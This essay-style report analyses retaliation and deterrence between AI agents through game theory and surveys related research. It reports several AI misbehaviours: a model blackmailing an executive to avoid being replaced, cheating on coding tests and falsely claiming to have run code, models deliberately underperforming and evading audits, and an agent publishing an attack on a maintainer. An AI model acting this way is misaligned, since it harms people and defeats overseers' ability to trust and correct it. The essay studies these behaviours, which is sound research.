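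Training records would help B judge what A is likely to want, but someone has to certify them. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) that an intermediary who vouches for an agent's training or parameters can take bribes at little risk if no single agent can prove the cheating. In the raid, a pretender would pay an auditor up to 4 for a false certificate, because passing the audit lets it keep 10 instead of 6.

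### What audits can find

A model that pretends it would retaliate but yields when a raid is real has a hidden behaviour. Researchers have begun to measure how well auditors can find hidden behaviours in language models, but they have not tested this one.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each trained not to confess. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

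| Audit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, all models | 35.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty, all models | 22.3% |
| Easiest group of models, average over all tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average over all tools | 22.2% |

The best tool had a second model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that examined a model's internal activity did less well overall. Adjusting that activity towards honesty was worse than using no tool, partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. No tool improved the success rate on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points over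 ordinary conversation.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two earlier audits from 2025. In one, three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. In the other, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

If B's test caught 58% of pretenders, about 34 of the 80 would pass along with the 20 vindictive agents. Only 37% of the agents that passed would be vindictive, far below the two thirds needed to deter B. The test would be enough only if at least 46% of all agents were vindictive to begin with. The comparison is rough. B's task is easier in one way, because B knows which behaviour to look for, and a stronger auditor might do better than Haiku 4.5. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

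*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way to find behaviours that a model doesn't show under questioning. The method is to train a small, randomly chosen part of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should start showing it more readily than one that doesn't.

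They tested this on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and on five controls without the hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two groups. After training with 5% of the trainable parameters, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. The method also detected a behaviour that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim it had run code when it hadn't. With 5% of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64% of the score it reached with all of them. It reached 0% for two behaviours it wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

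B could use this method by training a copy of A on examples of yielding to raids and comparing the copy with an agent known to be vindictive. However, Kane and colleagues haven't tried the method in a realistic audit and don't report how often it catches hidden behaviours. The method also requires access that A might not want to grant, since B could keep the copy and study it for other purposes.

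### Checking the action instead of the motive

If B can verify what will happen after a raid, it doesn't need to know what A wants. A simple retaliatory device is much easier to check than a desire for revenge. Suppose a device strikes back depending on the readings of ten yes-or-no sensors. B could test all 1,024 combinations of readings, leaving no untested input on which the device could behave differently. A language model that reads ordinary messages has far too many possible inputs for B to test them all.

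*Commitment and credibility* concludes that such simple mechanisms work well for destructive threats but may be unable to represent complex trade agreements. If so, agents that can't read each other's motives might find it easier to make believable threats than believable promises. But the post warns that the intelligent agent behind a readable device could still arrange the surroundings so that the device never acts. B may also find a kind of raid that the sensors don't register.

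Even a perfect inspection is useless if A runs something else afterwards. Attestation hardware addresses this problem with a chip that computes a short fingerprint of the software and weights loaded onto it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. B can then compare it with the fingerprint of the model or program it inspected. B has to trust the chip's maker, and a match doesn't show whether a neural network is disposed to retaliate. A could also have another machine that could stop the retaliation. A match is much more informative for a simple device, because B already knows how the device responds to every input.

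Cryptography is an alternative to trusting the chip. Sun and colleagues describe short proofs that a computer has carried out a computation correctly. In 2023 these proofs could handle neural networks up to the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but they made the networks take 10 to 20 times longer to run. Most systems in use at the time instead monitored agents and penalised violations afterwards. This is less demanding, but it fails when a rare violation earns far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite one such case that led to losses of $20 million.

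A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together so that no single party can easily alter it. A could use one to hold a bond that A loses if it yields, and B could check the terms by reading only a few lines of code.

The contract still depends on accurate reports of whether a raid has taken place. Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for blockchain organisations, treat this as a separate problem from the reliability of the contract itself. Someone could submit false reports, or flood the network so that true ones don't arrive. The operators who decide the order of entries can also see what others have submitted and insert their own entries just before or after. With such an operator's help, B might keep the report of its raid out of the record long enough for A to escape the penalty.

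### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency. The eight programs they had tested under full transparency play the Prisoner's Dilemma again, but each receives only an estimate of which program it is facing. A cautious program cooperates only if it assigns a high enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate under full transparency. B follows a similar rule in the raid, staying away only if the probability of retaliation is at least two thirds.

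They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the available information removes. When programs required a probability of 80%, at a transparency of 47% every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50%, a transparency of 14% was enough if the information came from how the opponent behaved towards others, and 7% was enough if it came from the structure of the opponent's code. When programs required certainty, only full transparency was enough.

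A small improvement in verification might therefore make a large difference or none, depending on whether it crosses a threshold. These thresholds apply to a small set of toy programs and can't be carried over to language models. They also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in proof length. Under the opposite assumption, programs still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

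A player has an undetectable deviation if it can swap its program for one that looks the same to its opponent but makes a different move. A theorem in the same work shows that if both players can always deviate undetectably to any move, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in a game without transparency. In the raid, B might know A's developer, model family and writing style in great detail, but this wouldn't help if A could replace a vindictive model with a placid one that matched it in all these respects.

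### What an inspection gives away

B may also learn things from an inspection that A would prefer to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example about two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers so little that country 2 will refuse and fight if its army is strong.

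Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point, which country 1 knows is in one of two places. Suppose country 1 would gain 2 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 3 from an attack on the wrong one. It would lose 0.5 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and would gain 2 by doing so. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse the inspection and fight a war that the inspection could have prevented.

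An agent that can prove something in its favour often does so, because others take silence as a bad sign. If A is truly vindictive, it therefore has a reason to accept an inspection, because refusing would make it look like it was pretending. But the inspection might also show B how to disable A's means of retaliation, and B could then raid A despite knowing that A is vindictive.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each agent uses a program that reveals its private information only to agents whose programs reveal theirs and keep to an agreed plan. If one agent deviates, the others punish it without revealing anything to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such arrangements can support any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could get while being punished, including outcomes that avoid war. In the example, country 2 would let inspectors in only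 once country 1 had bound itself not to attack the weak point.

Another risk of sharing code is that B may be able to read A's private information from it before revealing anything itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could separate the code for their strategy from the code that holds their secrets. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box and report only what the agents had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. For the raid, the copies could report only whether A would retaliate.

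Neither method proves that the code A shared is the code that governs its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton name this as an obstacle, and they also say that current AI systems lack the transparency and the ability to make conditional commitments that their proposal requires. Developers might have to coordinate in advance, because agents trained separately may not understand each other's commitments. A and B could coordinate if both wanted to avoid a fight, but a B that hopes to raid A has little reason to help build a box that would make A's threat believable.

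## What mistakes cost when retaliation cannot be called off

Even if B can verify that A retaliates against raiders, A may be wrong about whether B has raided it. So far A has always known what B did. Suppose instead that A relies on an alarm, which sounds with probability d if B raids and with probability e if B stays at home (a false alarm). A retaliates whenever the alarm sounds, even if nobody has wronged it.

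### How false alarms weaken a threat

If B raids, it gains 4 and loses 6 with probability d, for an average of 4 − 6d. If B stays at home, it loses 6 with probability e, for an average of −6e. B therefore stays at home only if d − e is at least two thirds. A false alarm weakens the threat as much as a missed raid does, because it lowers B's average payoff from staying at home.

| Alarm sounds if B raids (d) | Alarm sounds if B stays at home (e) | B's better choice | A's average | B's average |
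|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Stay at home | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | Stay at home | 9.85 | −0.3 |
| 90% | 20% | Stay at home | 9.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 30% | Raid | 3.3 | −1.4 |

In the last row B loses by raiding, but it would lose 1.8 by staying at home.

As long as the threat works and B never strikes back, A's errors lose it only 3e, while B loses 6e. If A's alarm never misses a raid but sounds in 30% of peaceful encounters, A still averages 9.1, far more than the 6 it would get by yielding, so it has little reason to buy a better alarm. Each false alarm destroys a total of 9, whereas an unresisted raid only moves 4 from A to B.

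Economists who study courts disagree about how much wrongful punishment weakens deterrence. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, separates mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. If A might blame B for a third agent's raid, B runs that risk whether or not it also raids. Both of B's options lose 6e, so deterrence requires only d ≥ 2/3. This assumes that A would punish B separately for each raid. If A can punish B only once, the condition becomes d(1 − e) ≥ 2/3, so false alarms matter again. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) reply that Lando's claim holds only in very limited circumstances and wrongful convictions generally do lower deterrence.

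*The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* argues that convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty don't generally weaken deterrence equally, even when the court is mistaken about the act. The difference depends largely on how often innocent people come before a court. If A investigates only one in five peaceful encounters and wrongly condemns B in a quarter of those investigations, e is 5%.

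### When the other side strikes back

Suppose B is vindictive too. B knows it did nothing, so it takes A's mistaken strike for an unprovoked attack and retaliates. If A loses a total of L in the feud that follows each false alarm, A averages 10 − eL. Yielding to raids would give A 6, so being vindictive is better for A only if e is below 4/L. That limit is 10% if L is 40, and 1% if L is 400.

L depends on how reliably the two sides answer each other's blows. Suppose that with every blow the striker loses 3 and the victim loses 6, and that each side answers a blow with probability s. A loses 3 by striking first. With probability s, B hits back and A loses 6. With probability s², B hits back and A strikes again, which restarts the sequence. A's expected loss is therefore L = 3 + 6s + s²L, which gives L = (3 + 6s)/(1 − s²). L is about 40 when each side answers 89% of blows, and about 400 when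 each answers just under 99%. If both sides answer every blow, L has no limit, and the feud ends only when one of them can no longer fight.

The prospect of a feud also makes deterrence easier. If B would lose 40 in a feud instead of 6 from a single strike, a d − e of only 10 percentage points is enough to deter B. Agents that fear feuds can therefore deter one another even with poor alarms, which start feuds by mistake.

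Software agents may also have far more encounters than people do. An agent with a thousand encounters a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would start about one feud a day.

### Noise in repeated games

Game theorists call these mistakes noise and have studied them mostly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Permanent retaliation, a strategy called grim trigger, does badly there. If two players use it and each makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, they cooperate for about 50 rounds on average and then stop for good.

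Macé and colleagues point out that training may not correct the harshness of grim trigger. If agents in training settle into cooperation backed by this strategy, they never carry out the punishment, so nothing selects against its harshness. Mistakes during training would set off the punishment, and the agents would then bear the results.

Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is also vulnerable to mistakes. If one of two such players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. In the game between the two programmers, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, two tit-for-tat players average about 2 each in the long run, however rare the mistakes are.

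*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) compares several remedies. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, but retaliates against only about two thirds of defections. When two generous players meet, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliations on average before they cooperate again. In the raid, an s of two thirds gives an L of 12.6, so A could tolerate false alarms in up to 32% of peaceful encounters, provided its threat still deterred B.

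Contrite tit for tat tracks which player is in the wrong. A player who defects without provocation loses its good standing. The other player may then defect once without losing its own, and the offender cooperates instead of retaliating. Both are back in good standing a round later.

However, this works only if the players agree about who was at fault. A player that wrongly believes the other is in bad standing retaliates, the other takes this for an offence, and they fall into the same cycle as tit-for-tat players. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite players survive very well when errors affect only what players do, but can't persist once players also misperceive each other.

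*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generosity is highly effective against players who haven't adapted to noise, while contrition is better against those who have. A third remedy, Pavlov, cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Wu and Axelrod judged that it was not robust. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a more cautious version of Pavlov that withstands mistakes in both acting and perceiving.

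A designer could give a vindictive agent something like contrition by having it not count a deserved blow as a wrong. The agent could also compensate anyone it attacks by mistake. If A always discovered its error and paid B 6, an innocent B would lose nothing, so d alone would have to reach two thirds. A would lose 9e instead of 3e, which would give it a stronger reason to improve its alarm.

People seem to become more patient when they know that mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's move. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. In the games with a one-in-eight error rate where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players still cooperated 63–77% of the time right after a partner's first defection, versus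 13–42% in comparable games without errors. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing, and the successful ones were similarly slow to retaliate.

That result applies only partly to the raid, because partners in the experiment had further rounds to repair the damage. If A and B meet only once, waiting for a second offence means never retaliating.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

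Some punishment has to remain, however, if agents can't see each other's actions clearly. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to restrict output. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price comes from secret overproduction or weak demand. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

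In Green and Porter's illustration, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel therefore has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in one. They report that estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s were roughly the same.

No firm in this model ever cheats, and every firm knows this. They still retaliate when prices are low, because if they didn't, each firm would gain by overproducing.

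The same thing happens to A. If its threat deters every raider, every alarm is false. An A that knew this and wanted revenge only on real raiders would ignore the alarm, and B could then raid safely. Suppose d = 95%, e = 5%, and A values revenge on a real raider at 5. Because retaliating costs 3, A must be at least 60% sure that B is guilty. If only 1% of encounters involve a raid, an alarm is right just 16% of the time, so A ignores it. Raids then increase until they occur in about 7% of encounters, when an alarm is right 60% of the time. An avenger that weighs the odds can't push raids below that level. Automatic retaliation can stop raids altogether, but every B it then punishes is innocent.

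With these figures, A needs to retaliate after only 74% of alarms to keep B at home, and an innocent B then loses 0.22 on average. In general, the smallest average loss to an innocent B that still deters is 4e/(d − e), which is zero only if there are no false alarms.

The cartel has one advantage over A because its firms, unlike A, need no special motive to punish. Once the other firms have started a price war, each firm does best by joining in.

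### Actions, intentions and standards

A can misread an action, for example by thinking B took goods that somebody else took. Better sensors and records reduce this kind of error.

A can also see correctly that B took the goods but misread its intention, since B may have followed a faulty instruction or mistaken the goods for its own. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, designed a strategy for this problem in the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma. It models how the other player normally behaves and treats a departure from that pattern as an accident unless the departure continues.

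Excusing accidents gives B a reason to disguise its raids as accidents. If B could disguise a quarter of them, the chance that A punishes a raid would fall from 95% to about 71%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, d − e would be about 66 percentage points, slightly too low to deter B.

Finally, A and B may agree about what happened and why but disagree about whether it was wrong, like Kokotajlo's two AIs with different ideas of bullying. Better observation doesn't help with such disagreements. Generosity helps less than it does with random errors, because those seldom repeat, while a disagreement about standards comes up again whenever the same situation does.

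### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow where officers had to check such warnings. He correctly judged the alarm to be false.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think the false alarm arose when high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to prevent false alarms, since the atmosphere would absorb such background light. Near the equinox, however, that angle could line up the sun, the clouds and the satellite so that the clouds acted as mirrors.

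Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. According to Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, he also noticed that ground-based radar showed no sign of an attack. He was comparing the warning with what a real attack would look like and with radar, which isn't affected by reflected sunlight.

Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. There were several levels of command above him, and Soviet plans apparently called for launching only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. His judgment still mattered, since he was under pressure to act and couldn't know what his superiors would do with a confirmed warning. The incident better supports having several points where people can stop a mistake than relying on one person's good sense. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union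 apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit the next year, so that it could always view the missile fields from two angles.

### An override that settles only the facts

An override limits the damage from errors in the same way, but it can also weaken the threat. Suppose d is 95%, e is 5% and each false alarm starts a feud in which A loses 400. A then averages −10, which is much worse than yielding to every raid. If an overseer blocks nine in ten mistaken strikes, e falls to 0.5% and A averages 8. B still stays at home as long as the overseer blocks no more than about 29% of justified strikes.

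A's owner is a poor choice of overseer, because an owner who cares only about goods would block justified strikes too. A's threat stays credible if the overseer may decide whether B raided but not whether retaliation is worthwhile. Likewise, Petrov had to report whether missiles were coming, not decide whether the Soviet Union should respond. An outsider who loses nothing when A retaliates could fill this role more credibly than the owner.

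Even an impartial overseer faces the problem from the cartel model. If the threat deters raids, nearly all alarms are false, so an overseer who goes by past experience would block every strike. The overseer has to judge each alarm on its own evidence and set aside how rarely raids happen.

Designers must also decide what the agent does when it can't reach its overseer. If it strikes anyway, the overseer can't stop it from acting on a false alarm. If it holds back, B can avoid retaliation by cutting the connection before raiding. As a compromise, Perimeter required signs of nuclear explosions as well as lost contact.

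### Waiting, escalating and weighing evidence

Revenge doesn't recover what A has lost, so A may lose little by delaying it. Suppose A waits for a second alarm, as accurate as the first and independent of it, and strikes only if both sound. The chance of punishing a real raid falls from 95% to about 90%, while the chance of punishing an innocent B falls from 5% to 0.25%. The gap is still 90 points, so the threat is as strong as before. With an L of 400, A's average payoff rises from −10 to 9.

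This depends heavily on the two alarms being independent. If half of the false alarms come from a cause that triggers both, as clouds might for two satellites with similar views, A averages no more than 0. A can also require too much confirmation. If it needed eight such alarms to agree, it would punish only 66% of raids, and B would raid. Waiting for confirmation is safe only if B can't use the time to disable A's means of retaliation or to escape.

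Retaliation can also start small and grow. With a 90-point difference between d and e, a strike that inflicts a loss of about 4.4 on B deters it as well as one that inflicts a loss of 6, and does less harm when A is mistaken. A smaller strike may also be less likely to start a feud. But if A only issues a warning after the first raid, and B knows this, B can raid once without being punished. If A later disregards that raid, B can do so again.

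Punishing only on strong evidence often works better than using a gradual scale of punishment. Suppose that clear evidence turns up after 60% of raids and in 0.5% of peaceful encounters, and that all other alarms come from weaker evidence. Taking 6.7 from B only on clear evidence deters it as well as taking 4.4 on any evidence. An innocent B then loses 0.03 on average instead of 0.22, although the few innocent agents that A does punish lose more.

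Legal economists describe the same trade-off. Obidzinski and Oytana (2016), in *How does the probability of convicting the wrong person affect the standard*, find that a higher standard of proof makes it harder to convict innocent people but lets more of the guilty go free and weakens deterrence. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the lower standard in common law suits a system concerned mainly with incentives, while civil law's higher standard gives more weight to avoiding errors. An agent whose mistakes could start a ruinous feud has reason to require the higher standard before retaliating, as long as it still punishes enough raids to deter them.

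### Whether transparency removes error or moves it

Transparency reduces errors about intentions. If A can read B's program and prove that it never raids, A can ignore any alarm about B. Transparency also exposes disagreements about what counts as a raid before they lead to a fight, because B can read A's rule and avoid whatever A would treat as one.

However, many errors about actions come from outside the code. Reading every line of the Soviet warning software would not have revealed that clouds over Montana were about to reflect the sun. A's rule for retaliating likewise depends on reports of what B did, and if a neural network interprets those reports, even A's owner may not know how it does so. On military uses of AI, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain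 that its assessment of a situation is correct.

Transparency can also add errors. If B can inspect A's alarm, it can look for a kind of raid that the alarm misses. A third agent, C, could look for a way to set the alarm off while B is at home, and so get A to attack B. If these tricks lowered d from 95% to 80% and raised e from 5% to 15%, d − e would fall to 65%, and A's threat would no longer deter B. A could publish its rule for retaliating and keep the workings of its alarm secret, but then B would not know how often the alarm sounds by mistake, which it needs to know to tell whether staying at home is worthwhile.

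## What current AI systems do when wronged

The examples so far have simply assumed what A and B want. Most real AI agents run on large language models, which are trained to predict text written by people and then trained further as assistants. That text contains many grudges and reprisals, so a model may have picked up a disposition to retaliate that nobody intended. Researchers have looked for such dispositions in several ways, but few of their experiments put a model in A's position.

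### Punishing unfairness to someone else

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people. In each round, one player divided 30 points with a second player, in splits ranging from equal to 20 to 10 in the divider's favour. The participant watched, holding 10 points, and could pay between 0 and 9 points, at a price fixed for that round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The second player received no compensation. Participants faced six divisions at ten prices, with new players every time, so punishing someone could not bring any later benefit.

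The agents were 1,017 copies each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. These models date from January 2024 to May 2025, and newer models are more capable.

All four models punished more often than people did. Liu and colleagues estimate that o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds, and DeepSeek-R1's about 45 times. People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed about as high for worse splits. Price affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was more expensive. The two models that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to price than the other two.

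The price of punishing had so little effect on all four models that they behaved more like followers of a rule against unequal splits than like agents with a moderate preference for punishing.

Participants also rated how pleasant and intense their feelings were before and after each decision. Every model except GPT-3.5 reported feeling better after punishing an unfair split than after accepting one, much like the satisfaction v in the raid. When Liu and colleagues left out the questions about feelings, people and models both punished less. The drop was larger for three of the models than for people, and about the same for o3-mini as for people.

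Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that something like an emotional state guides the models' decisions. But asking a model about feelings may also lead it to respond as if it were in a story about feelings, where characters often punish wrongdoers. The instructions also encouraged this kind of role-play by having each agent play a particular human participant, with that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological measures, including sensitivity to injustice. The participant was a bystander, so the experiment measured something closer to outrage than to revenge.

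### When the agent is the victim

Teo (2026) found almost no retaliation in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, played a public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put in a shared pot, where every token paid 0.4 to each of the four. Players could then spend tokens on punishment, and each token spent removed three from its target. Human free riders who have been punished often punish cooperators in return, but among the models the correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship.

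However, the models had little chance to retaliate. Punishment was anonymous, and the prompt that Teo prints for the punishment stage lists each player's contribution to the pot that round, but not whether anyone had punished the model. A vengeful model therefore could not have identified who had wronged it, and perhaps could not even have detected that it had been wronged.

Teo's other results are more informative about deterrence. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32. Three of the six model sizes mostly punished the players who had contributed most, while the largest leaned towards punishing those who had contributed least. Punishment can't deter free riding if it targets generous players, or if free riders don't expect it.

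A much more capable model did respond when another agent stopped cooperating. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro play the two-firm game from the discussion of spite, with 15 in place of 12. Two selfish firms would produce 5 each and earn 25 each, but they can earn 28.1 each if both produce 3.75. The agents had settled on 3.75 by the fifth round. In the sixth, the researchers made the other firm produce 5.625. The agent raised its own output to 5, which Yao and colleagues describe as retaliation.

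Most of that increase was in the agent's own interest. The agent's most profitable response to the other firm's output of 5.625 was to produce about 4.69, so only the last 0.31 was punishment. That extra output reduced the agent's profit by about 0.1 and the other firm's by about 1.8. Even this punishment may not have been deliberate, since two selfish firms would also produce 5 each, and the agent may have just gone back to competing.

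In the seventh round, the researchers cut the other firm's output to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75. They call the cut an apology, although it involved no words. It served as compensation because the other firm gave up profit.

Yao and colleagues also report that agents stop punishing in the final round because punishment can no longer achieve anything, which makes it instrumental rather than vengeful. The agents may also have been following instructions. In the prompt they print for cooperative play in their other game, Yao and colleagues tell the agent to punish an opponent that exploits it.

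Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, came closer to testing revenge. They asked eight models to choose among four ways of giving points to themselves and a rival. In one version, the options were (5, 7), (4, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, −6), with the model's own points first. The model chose once, learned whether it was ahead or behind, and could revise its choice. It then learned what the rival had supposedly chosen and could revise again.

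The models differed widely. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B cooperated throughout, while Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that hurt the rival heavily, even at a loss to itself. A Qwen 3 model began cooperatively but, after its rival made an aggressive choice that hurt it, gave up four points to lower the rival's score. Although this looks like revenge, the model may only have been trying to win, since the instructions described an evaluation out of 100 points and showed who was leading.

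Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave models questionnaires about envy. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash about being less intelligent than GPT-5-mini, it replied that "the audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating." The researchers caution that models may report emotions they don't have.

### Anger inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic examined a model's internal activity instead of relying on such reports. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To find a characteristic pattern for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity on the stories about it, subtracted the average across all emotions, and cleaned the result further. The pattern for anger activated, for example, when the model considered a request to make a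 game more engaging for young, low-income players who already spent heavily on its chance-based features.

To find out whether these patterns affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model was running, a method known as steering. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model, because the final one was too aware of being tested to resort to blackmail here. Steering at a strength of 0.05, which is measured relative to the normal size of the model's internal activity, had large effects:

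| Steering | Runs in which the model blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards desperation | 72% |
| Away from calm | 66% |
| Away from desperation, or towards calm | 0% |

Anger had a less regular effect. Blackmail became more common as anger increased to a strength of about 0.025, then less common. At a strength of 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of threatening to, which left it with nothing to bargain with.

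A little anger made the model more likely to threaten, which fits one part of Frank's theory. Strong anger made it do the harm without waiting to see whether the executive would give in, which exposes a weakness in another part. The model's threats were closer to extortion than to revenge, because it was trying to stop the company from replacing it.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the words the model was reading or writing at the time. They did not find a lasting emotional state. The model can look back at earlier text to work out how a character feels, so an agent might still hold a grudge by rereading its own notes. The grudge would then depend on those notes, and anyone who could edit them might be able to remove it.

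Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Increasing the strength of steering towards desperation from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, yet the steered model's writing could still look composed. B therefore can't rely on the tone of A's messages to reveal what is driving A. The researchers call the internal patterns they steered "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply that the model feels anything.

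### The agent whose code was rejected

In February 2026 an AI agent appeared to take revenge outside the laboratory. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected it because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution. The agent looked him up online and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of guarding his own position. It later published an apology.

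Shambaugh told the story on his own blog, and the agent's operator then came forward anonymously. The operator said that the agent was an experiment in contributing to scientific software, that it ran with very little supervision, and that the operator neither asked for the attack nor read it before it appeared. However, the agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it thought it was right. Outsiders can't easily check the operator's account, so a person may have been more involved in the post than the operator admitted.

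Even if the agent acted alone, its motive is unclear. It may have been trying to shame the project into accepting its code, or it may have been writing what an aggrieved programmer would write. In either case, its readiness to attack could not deter Shambaugh from rejecting the code, because he had no way of knowing about it. He was in the same position as a B that raids an A whose vindictiveness is hidden.

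The apology is also hard to interpret. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of apologies between language-model agents, cites evidence that models often apologise superficially to satisfy whoever is complaining. It therefore separates the words of an apology from what the agent does next. It also cites research in which people judged an apology to be more sincere when the person apologising sacrificed more to make it. By that standard, a blog post that a program can write in seconds is much weaker evidence of sincerity than the other firm's cut in output in the game with Gemini.

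### Models that write conditional programs

Language models can also write code that retaliates, which requires no anger. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such code. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, or 84% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones.

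The researchers then had agents running on Kimi K2, an open model, write programs to play against each other in ten matches of ten rounds each. Each program received its opponent's code as input. After each match, the agents saw each other's programs and the results, and wrote new programs for the next one. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

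The agents followed these goals. Cooperative ones mostly wrote defences against exploitation, while deceptive ones tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones that often wrote misleading code. The cooperative agents lost only moderately to the others. In simulations where higher-scoring types spread, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

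The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match, and much less afterwards. In the first match, an agent had not seen its opponent's code while writing, so only its program could examine that code. In later matches, the agent could study the opponent's previous program and write its next one in response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many resembled tit for tat, which does not use the opponent's code.

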